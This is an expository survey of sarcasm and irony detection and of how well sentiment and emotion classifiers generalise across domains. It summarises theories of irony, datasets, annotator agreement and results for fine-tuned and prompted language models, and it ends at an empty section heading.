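Situational irony is a property of events, such as a fire station burning down, and a post that simply reports the fire is literal. Hyperbole exaggerates but usually keeps the attitude the words suggest, so "I've been waiting forever" is still a complaint. Jokes aim to amuse and need not involve a view the speaker rejects. Liars and ironists both say things they don't believe, but a liar needs to fool the audience, while an ironist normally wants the audience to recognize the irony. A sentiment tool that labels a fake five-star review positive therefore assigns the sentiment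 the writer meant to convey.

### Saying the opposite, echoing and pretending

On the traditional account, associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, an ironic speaker means the opposite of what they say, so "Great, another delay" means that the delay is bad. If irony always worked this way, a tool could handle it by detecting it and reversing the polarity.

Popa-Wyatt (2014) explains that the traditional account of irony leaves out the speaker's attitude, which may be mocking, scornful or teasing. When a train is late, everyone on the platform already knows that the delay is bad, so a passenger who only wanted to convey that would have little reason to speak.

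The account also fails when an ironic remark is true. Giora (1998), in *Irony*, discusses a farmer in a drought-stricken area who makes such a remark on a hot day. If the farmer says "Not a cloud in the sky", he or she doesn't mean that the sky is cloudy, so reversing the literal meaning gives the wrong result. One explanation Giora describes is that the remark doesn't suit its context, because the farmer wants rain.

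*The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006) compares two later accounts that make the attitude central. In one, the echoic account, the speaker echoes a thought or remark that could be attributed to someone and tacitly rejects it. The farmer might be echoing people who welcome sunshine, and the passenger the hope that the journey would go well. Critics object that the source of the echo is often vague, since nobody on the platform has called delays great. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, still maintain that verbal irony is always echoic. Allowing vague sources lets their account cover more cases but makes it harder to test.

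On the pretence account, the speaker pretends to make a sincere remark and expects the audience to notice the pretence. The passenger pretends to be delighted by delays. In Clark and Gerrig's version, as Giora describes it, the speaker addresses the remark to an imaginary listener who might take it as sincere.

On either account, understanding irony means working out which view the speaker rejects, and that view may appear nowhere in the text.

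### Why the cue often lies outside the text

*Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* uses an example much like "Great, another delay" to show why tools that rely on individual words fail. VADER, for example, counts "great" as strong praise. Readers recognise the complaint because they know people rarely enjoy delays.

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, express this as a rule. A text is sarcastic if

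sign(literal evaluation) ≠ sign(expected evaluation)

The literal evaluation of a post and people's normal evaluation of the situation it describes both run from −1 to 1, and anything within 0.05 of zero counts as neutral. If the literal evaluation of "Great, another delay" is 0.8 and people would normally rate a delay at −0.7, the signs differ and the post is sarcastic.

The rule has exceptions. "My train is delayed" has a neutral literal evaluation and a negative expected one, so the rule would label a plain report sarcastic. A student with an unfinished essay might also sincerely write "Great, another delay" when the deadline is postponed. Inoshita and Mizuno's program therefore supplements the rule. A language model estimates the two evaluations and the speaker's likely intention, and a simple classifier combines the results. These estimates can still be wrong because the model has to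 infer the situation from the text.

Sometimes nothing in the text shows that it is sarcastic. In one tweet from *iSarcasm*, a dataset by Oprea and Magdy (2019), the writer thanks an author "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The writer explained that the author had berated them at the event. A reader who didn't know this would probably take the thanks as sincere.

The words of a single comment can be very weak evidence of sarcasm. In *Sarcasm Detection on Reddit Using Classical Machine Learning and Feature Engineering* (2025), the best of four simple classifiers correctly labeled about 56.5% of Reddit comments without their context. Half of the comments were sarcastic, so guessing would have scored 50%.

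In speech, the voice and face provide further cues, such as a flat tone or rolling eyes during "Oh, that's just great". *SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process sound and video as well as words. Even with all three, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, had a macro-F1 of only 0.55 on a balanced set of English clips. Training it to reason from evidence in the clips raised this to 0.72, so the model had to learn how to use the cues as well as have access to them. Written posts lack these cues, except where the writer substitutes emoji or unusual spelling.

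### Three sources of labels

Some writers mark their sarcasm with #sarcasm on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit. Researchers can build huge datasets with little effort by treating tagged posts as sarcastic and other posts as sincere. Oprea and Magdy list several problems with this method. A tag can be the subject of a post, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and many sarcastic posts have no tag. People may also add tags mainly when readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm. A classifier trained on these labels learns to recognize the kinds of posts people tag, which may be quite different from sarcastic posts on a forum where nobody uses tags.

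Other researchers ask outside annotators to judge the posts. For one older dataset, the annotators saw the tweets without their sarcasm tags. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 831 of the tagged tweets, and the annotators had judged 486 of them (58%) not sarcastic. Either many of the tags were misleading or the sarcasm was hard to recognise without them. A classifier trained on annotators' labels learns what sounds sarcastic to people like those annotators.

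Oprea and Magdy instead asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it without sarcasm, and a linguist checked their answers. The resulting dataset, iSarcasm, has 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others, none with the usual sarcasm tags. A classifier trained on these labels should learn what authors intend, but some of the sarcasm may be impossible for any outsider to recognise. The ratio of sarcastic to non-sarcastic tweets is also artificial, because the researchers fixed how many of each to request.

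Earlier sarcasm detection models reached an F1 of at most 0.36 for the sarcastic class on the iSarcasm dataset, whereas the same models had scored up to 0.87 on older datasets. Part of this gap arises because only 87 of the 459 tweets in the test set are sarcastic. Even so, the best model barely beat the 0.32 that a program would have scored by labeling every tweet sarcastic.

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, compare writers' and outsiders' labels more cleanly. They asked people to imagine situations such as receiving a watering can as a birthday present when they own no plants, and type what they would say. The writers then rated their own replies for sarcasm, and several other people rated each reply. Three pretrained models, each fine-tuned and tested on these replies, scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher with the outsiders'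 labels than with the writers' own. Outsiders' labels are easier to predict, as one would expect, but the difference is much too small to explain all of the trouble with iSarcasm.

### How far people agree

Oprea and Magdy also asked three outsiders to judge each tweet in their test set. Pairwise agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.36 to 0.39, even though the researchers had matched them by gender and country to reduce cultural differences. By majority vote, the outsiders identified 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets but also labelled 50 sincere tweets sarcastic, for an F1 of 0.62.

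How well annotators agree on what is sarcastic depends on the material. Jang and Frassinelli report a kappa of only 0.23 for most of the scenes in a dataset of TV comedies, although the annotators could watch the videos. In a dataset of posts from debate sites, nine annotators agreed 80% of the time on the part for which figures exist. Debate posts tend to contain openly aggressive sarcasm, which is probably easier to recognise.

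Sarcasm labels depend on who assigns them. Oprea and Magdy describe an experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. The Indian annotators disagreed with each other more than the Americans did, and the two groups disagreed with each other more than either did internally. There may therefore be no single group of annotators who can reliably recognise everyone's sarcasm on a forum with international users.

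### From one sarcasm dataset to another

Jang and Frassinelli tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of sarcasm could recognise another. They used their own dataset of replies, the TV scenes, the debate posts and an expanded version of iSarcasm, and made half of the examples in each dataset sarcastic. The table gives F-scores for BERT, with outsiders' labels for the replies and without any preceding conversation. Where BERT was trained and tested on the same dataset, the test examples were held back from training.

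| Trained on | Same dataset | Replies | TV scenes | Debate posts | Tweets labelled by authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 0.70 | – | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TV scenes | 0.63 | 0.52 | – | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debate posts | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – | 0.45 |
| Tweets labelled by authors | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | – |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on these balanced sets, so most of the transfers did no better than guessing. The classifier trained on debate posts had the best score on its own dataset but scored over 0.3 lower on each of the others. RoBERTa did slightly better after training on debate posts, scoring 0.80 on held-back posts and between 0.39 and 0.54 on the other datasets.

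To find out why, Jang and Frassinelli looked at sarcastic examples that BERT recognised only after training on the same dataset. The examples from debate posts contained many angry words and swear words. Those from the replies often contained words of agreement, such as "yes", and exclamations, such as "oh my god". The classifiers had apparently learned how people tend to be sarcastic in each setting. Anger is a useful clue on a debate site, but it doesn't help a classifier recognise a friend's deadpan remark.

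Including the preceding conversation raised scores on the same dataset by at most 0.03 and didn't improve transfer to other datasets. This is surprising if the cue often lies outside the text. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that the cause may be the way they joined the context to the reply, or the short training. A few sentences describing an imagined situation also leave out most of what friends know about each other.

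Adding a ready-made sarcasm detector to a sentiment tool is risky. The detector's published score may come from tests on a different style of sarcasm, and it may introduce more errors than it removes.

### How much irony lowers sentiment accuracy

Measuring the loss of accuracy directly requires posts labeled for both irony and sentiment. The iSarcasm dataset has no sentiment labels, so *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (Shroff, 2026) measured a sentiment classifier's confidence instead of its accuracy. The classifier, a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets, had an average confidence of 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 non-sarcastic tweets.

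The difference is statistically significant but too small to help much in finding sarcasm. Shroff's test statistic implies that the classifier would be less confident about a randomly chosen sarcastic tweet than a randomly chosen non-sarcastic one only about 55% of the time. Setting aside low-confidence tweets would therefore leave most of the sarcasm in the results.

Simple arithmetic limits how much irony can lower overall accuracy. If q is the share of ironic posts, then

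overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on other posts + q × accuracy on ironic posts

Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier estimates that 8% to 12% of utterances are sarcastic. If 10% of posts are ironic and a tool correctly labels 85% of the other posts but only 40% of the ironic ones, its overall accuracy is 80.5%, compared with 85% if no posts were ironic. Even if the tool mislabeled every ironic post, its accuracy would be only 8.5 points below that 85%.

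Sarcasm can distort a particular result much more than it lowers overall accuracy. Among posts about late trains, perhaps 40% of those with positive words are sarcastic. A tool that takes them literally would count them as praise, while its accuracy on the whole forum remained respectable.

The direction of the errors can also depend on the tool. *SarcasTraps* (2026) tests models on Turkish hate speech detection, a related task, using examples labelled for both hate and sarcasm. Fine-tuned classifiers tended to miss sarcastic hateful posts. Prompted models found more of them but wrongly flagged more harmless sarcasm as hateful. Replacing a fine-tuned classifier with a prompted model could therefore turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

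### Irony detection by prompted models

In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert tested two inexpensive models, as they stood in January 2025, on 1,000 tweets from the irony task of SemEval-2018, a language processing competition. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes and weighted by class size, followed by recall for each class.

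| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: F1 | Ironic found | Non-ironic recognised | Gemini 1.5 Flash: F1 | Ironic found | Non-ironic recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.73 | 80% | 67% | 0.41 | 99% | 6% |
| One ironic example | 0.72 | 83% | 62% | 0.57 | 94% | 28% |
| Four examples, two of each kind | 0.76 | 78% | 73% | 0.56 | 93% | 28% |
| One worked example of step-by-step reasoning | 0.66 | 87% | 47% | 0.60 | 88% | 37% |
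| Instruction to reason, no example | 0.62 | 89% | 38% | 0.44 | 97% | 11% |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 0.56 | 88% | 31% | 0.44 | 96% | 13% |

Without help, Gemini labelled 99% of the ironic tweets as ironic, but it also labelled 94% of the others that way, so the first figure is little evidence that it can recognise irony. The wording of the question may have contributed to the false positives. It asked whether the text contained "ironic or sarcastic elements", and a model can find some such element in many sincere posts. GPT-4o-mini's small gain from four examples was not statistically significant.

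Newer models can do far better, at least on some material, but not all of them do. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (February 2026) includes a set of posts with difficult sarcasm. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, recognised the sarcasm in all of them, and GPT-5 Mini in 99%. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, recognised it in only 4.6%.

The older models' results on this benchmark are harder to reconcile with those of Schmitt and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini found 80% of the ironic tweets in their test but about 26% of the difficult sarcastic posts in this one. A model's ability to detect irony evidently depends on the texts and how the task is set up. Since so many models scored close to 100%, the benchmark's sarcasm is probably clearer than iSarcasm's, which people often disagreed about. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that current models understand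 sarcasm when there are enough clues, but weaker evidence that they can recognise it in a stranger's tweet.

Detection also depends on the type of sarcasm. *Sarc7* (2025) divides sarcasm into seven types and records the most common mistake for each. When GPT-4o misclassified deadpan, polite or self-deprecating sarcasm, it most often chose "not sarcastic". When it misclassified raging or brooding sarcasm, it usually chose another type of sarcasm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often chose "not sarcastic" only for the deadpan type. These results suggest that restrained sarcasm is easier to miss, although they do not show how often each model misclassified each type.

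### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

In Schmitt and colleagues' test, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step made it more likely to find irony in sincere tweets. One person tweeted that it was "kind of amazing" that a basketball team had obtained two players for one. The model correctly labelled the tweet non-ironic without reasoning, but changed its answer when asked to reason, with the explanation that the remark could be ironic because the players differed in value. This explanation sounds plausible, which makes the error harder for a user to notice.

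The same technique improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 from 0.41 to 0.60. Without it, the model called almost everything ironic, so any prompt that made it answer "no" more often would probably have helped. Gemini with reasoning still scored lower than GPT-4o-mini without reasoning.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAM-SD*, compared more elaborate methods on four datasets of debate posts, TV dialogue and tweets. These are some of the average macro-F1 scores:

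| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o with prompts that look for a contradiction | 0.71 |
| RAM-SD without retrieved examples | 0.75 |
| RAM-SD | 0.78 |

Ordinary reasoning again made the results much worse. Prompts about contradictions helped mainly on the tweets, where the score rose by 0.07, compared with less than 0.03 on each of the other datasets. RAM-SD, which also runs on GPT-4o, first retrieves three sarcastic and three sincere texts similar to the post. It then chooses a plan for the suspected type of sarcasm, uses several prompts to analyse different aspects, such as exaggeration or background knowledge, and combines the answers. Most of its advantage over GPT-4o alone remained without the retrieved examples, so organising the analysis seems to help. However, a user has to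 pay for several calls to the model per post.

The evidence therefore counts against simply telling these older models to think step by step, but not against reasoning in general. Prompting a model only for an explanation may lead it to justify a reading of irony, while a more structured prompt makes it compare the words with a likely situation. Training may matter more than prompting, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment with video clips. Models trained to reason might not show the losses seen in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so users should test them with and without reasoning.

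### When few posts are ironic

About half of the tweets in the SemEval-2018 test were ironic, but irony is much rarer on most forums, which greatly reduces precision, as with any rare label. Suppose that 5% of posts are ironic and that GPT-4o-mini, given four examples, performs as well as it did on the tweets. Out of 1,000 posts:

- It flags 78% of the 50 ironic posts, or 39.
- It flags 27% of the 950 other posts, or about 257.

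Only 39 of about 296 flagged posts, or 13%, are ironic. Reversing the sentiment label of every flagged post would correct at most 39 labels but also reverse the labels of 257 sincere posts. Even if 10% of all posts were ironic, only 24% of flagged posts would be.

If 5% of all posts are ironic, the model could flag at most about 4% of the sincere ones for half of its flagged posts to be ironic. Gemini 1.5 Flash with the question alone would flag nearly every post, so about 5% of its flagged posts would be ironic, the same share as in the whole forum.

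People would face the same problem. In iSarcasm, the annotators' majority vote found 70% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. If 5% of posts were sarcastic, those rates would mean that only about 22% of the posts they flagged were intended as sarcasm. Some of the errors are therefore due to the rarity of irony and the lack of context rather than to the model.

### Irony and a switch into Pidgin

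Writers who use more than one language variety may also signal irony by switching between them. Achi argues that a Nigerian speaker's switch from Standard English into Nigerian Pidgin may itself signal sarcasm. A tool that normalises all text into Standard English would remove this cue. But Achi says the switch can also express solidarity or rising emotion, so detecting it would not be enough to show whether the speaker was being sarcastic.

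Context can reverse a sentence's meaning even within one language variety. The Pidgin sentence "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but a sarcastic complaint when said to a mechanic who has returned a car with the same fault for the third time. The wording is identical in both cases, so no list of Pidgin words could distinguish them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged irony correctly for 96.6% of Achi's invented remarks, although it usually misidentified their language variety. All but one of the remarks came with a written description of the situation, which may have made the irony clear even without the switch, so this result doesn't show that the switch is unimportant. Testing Achi's idea would require comparing the same remarks with and without the switch, preferably in real posts labeled by several Nigerian readers.

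The exception was "Dem don start again", which Achi deliberately presented without context, so the correct answer was that there was not enough information to tell what the speaker intended. Many forum posts have the same problem, and a tool whose only labels are "ironic" and "not ironic" cannot mark them as unclear.

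## How well language models generalise across domains

Most of Jang and Frassinelli's sarcasm classifiers did no better than guessing on a new kind of sarcasm. Classifiers of ordinary sentiment usually keep more of their accuracy on new text, but reported losses range from nothing to over 40 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, and much of the rest comes from how researchers chose the new texts and what the labels in each dataset mean.

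In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested pretrained networks on seven datasets with realistic changes in the texts and found that their performance dropped much less than that of older models. Later researchers looked for cases where pretrained networks still failed.

### From product reviews to tweets

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark of five language tasks and 20 datasets. For sentiment, they fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained network, to classify Amazon reviews as positive, neutral or negative, then tested it on other datasets without further training.

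| Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Amazon reviews held back from training | 90.9% |
| IMDb film reviews | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 75.2% |
| Tweets | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | 47.4% |

The model lost no accuracy on IMDb and almost none on Yelp, but it classified only about half of the tweets correctly. Random guessing would have scored 33% on them.

BOSS uses only the last three collections as its out-of-domain tests for sentiment. Yuan and colleagues first gathered candidate datasets for each task and removed those that were too similar to the training set or came from the same source as another candidate. From the rest, they kept those on which the model lost the most accuracy. For detecting toxic comments, for example, they dropped a set of forum posts because the model still labelled 80% of them correctly. This selection raises the average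 drop in sentiment accuracy from 20 points across all five collections in the table to 33 points across the three they kept.

Yuan and colleagues chose hard tests because most earlier studies of sentiment had moved models from one set of reviews to another, which is a mild change. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assembled 13 out-of-domain datasets for eight tasks, and its sentiment test applies a model trained on film sentences to reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. Yuan and colleagues object that its datasets were chosen mainly for their popularity. Testing only easy transfers understates the risk to someone analysing a forum. Known failures show how badly a transfer can go, but the average loss across them is a poor estimate of what a typical user will lose.

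The collections also differ in ways that have little to do with language. DynaSent is adversarial, meaning its creators looked for sentences that earlier sentiment models got wrong. IMDb has no neutral class, so the model could only err there by confusing praise with criticism or by answering "neutral". Yuan and colleagues also removed all two-star and four-star reviews from the Amazon and Yelp data, and the mildly positive and negative sentences from the film data. They did not filter the tweets this way, so the tweets included lukewarm opinions of a kind absent from the training data.

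Neutral tweets may be the largest source of error. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means three stars, and people who give three stars usually have a mixed or middling opinion of the product. Many neutral tweets, such as announcements of when a match starts, contain no opinion. A model that got every neutral tweet wrong and 75% of the others right would score 50%, because each class made up a third of the test. The overall accuracy of 49.9% is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

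### Similar texts, different losses

Yuan and colleagues measured how similar the datasets were by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts' meanings. This measure did not predict the loss of accuracy. The figures for toxic comments show the problem clearly. They trained the model on comments from a news commenting platform, where it scored 87%, and compared seven other collections with that one:

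| Test texts | Similarity to training texts (maximum 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered comments from the same platform | 95 | 57% |
| Abusive posts from a social network | 80 | 74% |
| Tweets labelled as offensive or not | 76 | 85% |
| Tweets with implicit hate | 69 | 64% |
| White-supremacist forum | 67 | 80% |
| Machine-written statements | 62 | 69% |
| Tweets found by searching for toxic words | 51 | 76% |

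The correlation between similarity and accuracy is −0.41, so the model tended to do worse on more similar texts. The negative correlation depends on the altered comments, to which Yuan and colleagues had added typing errors and distracting sentences. Without them the correlation is 0.19, which is negligible with six collections. The least similar texts were fairly easy, presumably because openly toxic words are a strong clue on any site. Implicit hate was hard because it lacks those words. A similarity score alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a new collection will be easy or hard.

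In some cases, in-domain accuracy is a better guide to accuracy in other domains. Yuan and colleagues trained many versions of their models, varying the size of the network, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of weights they adjusted. For sentiment, versions that were more accurate on the in-domain Amazon reviews were also more accurate on the other collections. With larger networks, each extra point of accuracy on Amazon went with a larger gain on the other collections.

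Yuan and colleagues suggest that networks learn shortcuts in the training data first and the task itself later, which would explain why the last few points of in-domain accuracy can come with large gains in other domains. But the pattern reversed on the altered comments, where versions that did better on the original comments did worse, perhaps because they depended more on the clues that the alterations had removed. They also removed outlying points by hand before fitting their lines, so the relationships look tidier than the full results. All the versions for a task learned from the same training set, so the correlation gives a user some reason to prefer the better of two classifiers trained on the same reviews, but no way to compare one trained on reviews with one trained on tweets.

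### Why five robustness methods barely helped

Yuan and colleagues then tried five established methods for making a classifier less sensitive to changes in the text:

- EDA adds altered copies of the training texts, with some words replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted.
- FreeLB slightly distorts the numbers that represent each word during training, in the direction that does most harm, so that the network learns to tolerate such changes.
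- Focal loss gives more weight to training examples that the network finds hard.
- Label smoothing trains the network to be less certain of its answers.
- The ensemble method trains the network alongside a simple model meant to absorb the shortcuts, so that the main network relies on them less.

These are the accuracies on sentiment. The last column averages the three collections from outside Amazon.

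| Method | Amazon | DynaSent | Tweets | Film sentences | Average outside Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.9% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% | 57.5% |
| EDA | 91.7% | 46.4% | 48.0% | 75.8% | 56.7% |
| FreeLB | 91.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| Focal loss | 91.0% | 46.2% | 50.1% | 76.8% | 57.7% |
| Label smoothing | 90.2% | 47.3% | 46.4% | 76.2% | 56.6% |
| Ensemble | 50.7% | 41.8% | 55.0% | 63.4% | 53.4% |

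The best average gain recovered 0.2 of the 33 points lost. The ensemble method raised accuracy on tweets by five points but nearly halved accuracy on Amazon reviews.

A likely reason is that all five methods use only the Amazon reviews and their labels. They can make a network rely less on shortcuts in those reviews, but they provide no information about what people write on Twitter or what the annotators of the tweets meant by "neutral". FreeLB did raise accuracy on the altered toxic comments, from 57% to 64%. Those comments differ from the training texts mainly by small distortions, which FreeLB trains a network to handle.

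### Fine-tuned and prompted models on the same tests

BOSS also includes an early comparison between fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models. These are some of its results for sentiment. T5-3B is a larger version of T5-large, and T0-3B is a version of the same network trained to follow instructions. The prompted models received examples only in the last row.

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | Tweets | Film sentences |
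|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.9% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.6% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 74.1% |
| T0-3B, prompted | 88.3% | 43.8% | 41.1% | 58.8% |
| LLaMA-7B, prompted | 75.7% | 54.1% | 37.6% | 46.4% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 85.6% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted with Amazon examples | 87.8% | 77.2% | 65.3% | 75.1% |

GPT-3.5 was five points less accurate than T5-large on Amazon reviews, but 18 points more accurate on tweets and 27 on DynaSent. Yuan and colleagues (2023) conclude that users with enough labelled text from their own domain should fine-tune a classifier, and that a prompted large model is the better choice for other text.

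The advice is reasonable, but the results don't show that prompting itself generalises better, because GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than T5. Comparing T5-3B with T0-3B is fairer because they are the same size and come from the same original network. T5-3B, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, beat the prompted T0-3B on all four collections, by 15 points on film sentences. LLaMA-7B, another prompted model, also did much worse than the fine-tuned classifiers on tweets and film sentences. GPT-3.5's advantage therefore seems to come from its own training.

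The choice of tests also favoured GPT-3.5. Yuan and colleagues selected the three collections partly because T5-large failed on them, and a different model would probably not fail on exactly the same texts. The comparison leaves out IMDb and Yelp, where T5-large did well. On film sentences, where T5-large lost the least accuracy, GPT-3.5 was ahead by only two points.

Worked examples in a prompt can also make a language model less accurate on text from other domains. Adding Amazon reviews to the prompt improved GPT-3.5's results on DynaSent but made them slightly worse on tweets and film sentences. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, found that GPT-4 performed significantly worse at identifying a text's genre when the examples in the prompt were about one subject, such as travel, and the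 test texts were about another, such as history. Subject should be irrelevant to that task, so the examples had apparently influenced the model in a way the researchers did not intend.

### Forty-eight emotion corpora

A larger and much newer comparison covers emotion analysis, which is closely related to sentiment analysis but uses labels such as anger or joy. In *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, Klinger (2026) converted 48 collections of labelled English and German texts to one format, including tweets, news headlines, conversations and literature. Klinger then trained models on individual collections and tested each model on every other collection that shared labels with its training data.

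The main measure is the transfer ratio, which is a model's score on a collection it was not trained on, divided by the score of the model trained on that collection. If a classifier trained on tweets has a macro-F1 of 0.30 on headlines and one trained on headlines has 0.50, the ratio is 60%. The ratio adjusts for the difficulty of each collection, since even models tested on the collection they were trained on had macro-F1 scores ranging from 0.17 to 0.97. XLM-R and DeBERTa in the table are pretrained networks similar to BERT.

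| What the model had to do | XLM-R | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Identify emotions in a new collection of the same kind of text | 65% | 67% |
| Identify emotions in a different kind of text | 53% | 57% |
| Rate valence and arousal in a new collection | 86% | 90% |

These are medians, and individual results vary widely. In 56 cases a foreign model even beat the collection's own model, mostly because the collection was too small to train a good one.

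When trained on one kind of English text and tested on another, a classifier that only counted words kept 51% of the score of a similar classifier trained on the target text. XLM-R kept 55% and DeBERTa 57%. Pretraining raised scores on both familiar and unfamiliar collections, so the relative gap between them closed only slightly.

Valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is) appear to transfer far better than emotion labels. Valence is the closest of these measures to sentiment. But Klinger measured both by the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, which hides some differences between collections. If one collection's annotators rate every text half a point higher than another's, the correlation stays the same. If the annotators had to choose between "positive" and "neutral", the same difference in standards would change many labels and lower the macro-F1.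 The figures of 86% and 90% therefore suggest that models can roughly rank unfamiliar texts from unpleasant to pleasant, but they don't show that positive, neutral or negative labels would transfer equally well.

Training on many collections at once improved generalisation. Klinger trained a single model on all the human-labelled collections, and it scored close to the specialised models on their own data. When Klinger left one collection out of the training, the joint model reached 69% of the score of that collection's own model, compared with 54% for a typical model trained on one other collection. The joint model had a macro-F1 of only 0.35 on 300 newly labelled texts from other sources, including requests to chatbots and passages from novels.

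Klinger also tested prompted models, which received only an instruction and no examples. On four basic emotions (anger, fear, joy and sadness), Llama 3.3 70B had an average macro-F1 of 0.65, slightly above the 0.63 of classifiers trained on each collection's own labels. It beat them on 25 of 39 tests.

On the fuller label sets, the three largest prompted models typically reached 89% to 92% of the specialised classifiers' scores. This is well above the 53% to 69% that the smaller trained models retained on collections they were not trained on, though the two sets of tests differ. The prompted models did worst on "no emotion", where their F1 was 0.17 to 0.26 lower than the classifiers'. Klinger attributes this to differences in how collections define "no emotion", which a prompt hardly conveys.

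### Different language or different labels?

A model can lose accuracy on a new collection because it misinterprets the texts, in which case a stronger model should help. It can also lose accuracy because the collection follows a different labelling rule, and then even a model that interpreted every text correctly would lose accuracy unless it was given the rule. Most transfer experiments change the texts and the labelling rule together, so their results don't show how much each contributes to the loss.

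One of Klinger's comparisons comes close to separating the effect of different labels from the effect of different kinds of text. It uses a collection of news headlines labelled both for the emotion of a person in the headline and for the emotion a reader feels. When tested on readers' emotions, a classifier trained on the first kind of label kept 49% of the score of one trained on the second. In the other direction, the reader classifier kept only 37%. These losses are at least as large as the typical loss between different kinds of text, even though all the text was headlines. The ratios are imprecise because readers' emotions are very hard to predict (the classifier trained on them has a macro-F1 of only 0.17). Most pairs of sentiment datasets also differ less in what their labels describe than these two sets of labels do.

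Other results from the same study suggest that the models generalise poorly because their training collections were labelled differently. Klinger compared the models on seven sets of texts that none of them had trained on. The median agreement between classifiers trained on different collections was a kappa of 0.07, barely above chance. They disagreed even on whether a text expressed any emotion. The joint model classified 69% of headlines from the Australian broadcaster ABC as having no emotion, compared with 1% for a model trained only on news and 23% for Llama 3.3 70B. A pretrained network is unlikely to misunderstand so many plain headlines, so each model had probably learned a different threshold for what counts as emotional.

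Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to split the loss into parts. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on English tweets labelled as offensive or not, then tested it on another dataset with posts in English, French and Arabic. They defined

dataset effect = score on the old English test − score on the new English posts

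language effect = score on the new English posts − score on the new French or Arabic posts

Changing the dataset reduced accuracy much more than changing the language did, so switching from one English dataset to another lowered accuracy more than switching from English to French or Arabic.

The dataset effect still combines several differences between the two datasets. They define offensiveness differently. Annotators of the new one could attach several labels to a post, and Ren and colleagues counted a post as inoffensive only if its sole label was "normal". A post labelled only "fearful" would therefore count as offensive. The class balance also differs, since about two thirds of the original tweets are inoffensive but only 11.8% of the new English posts are.

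This label shift alone could lower macro-F1 by about 0.10, even if the language and the definition of offensive stayed the same. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of offensive posts and 80% of inoffensive ones in any dataset. If two thirds of the posts are inoffensive, its macro-F1 is 0.78. If only 11.8% are inoffensive, it falls to 0.68, because mislabelled offensive posts now outnumber the inoffensive posts the classifier gets right.

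The same problem affects the comparison between languages. Of the Arabic posts, 27.3% are inoffensive, which would give this classifier a macro-F1 of 0.77. It would score higher in Arabic than in English without being more accurate on either class. Ren and colleagues therefore probably underestimated the effect of language. They conclude that class balance matters more for transfer between languages than how different the languages are.

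A small experiment on sentiment suggests that part of the error can also be a simple bias in the model. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable "positive" was than "negative" as the answer to a prompt in two small Qwen2.5 models. They trained simple correction programs on film sentences or tweets and applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. The corrections improved accuracy, but programs that also used information about emotions from inside the model did not consistently beat those that only adjusted the cut-off between the two answers. The models apparently had much the same bias towards one answer in different domains. However, the test used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and had no neutral class, so a cut-off that worked there might not work on a forum.

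Different definitions probably explain a large part of the accuracy loss for emotion labels, but their share of the loss for sentiment is less certain. The sharp drop on tweets in BOSS could come from a different meaning of "neutral", unfamiliar language, or both. GPT-3.5 scored much higher on the same tweets, reaching 68% without learning the annotators' rule from examples, so the rule can't account for all of T5-large's errors.

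### Small models and new users

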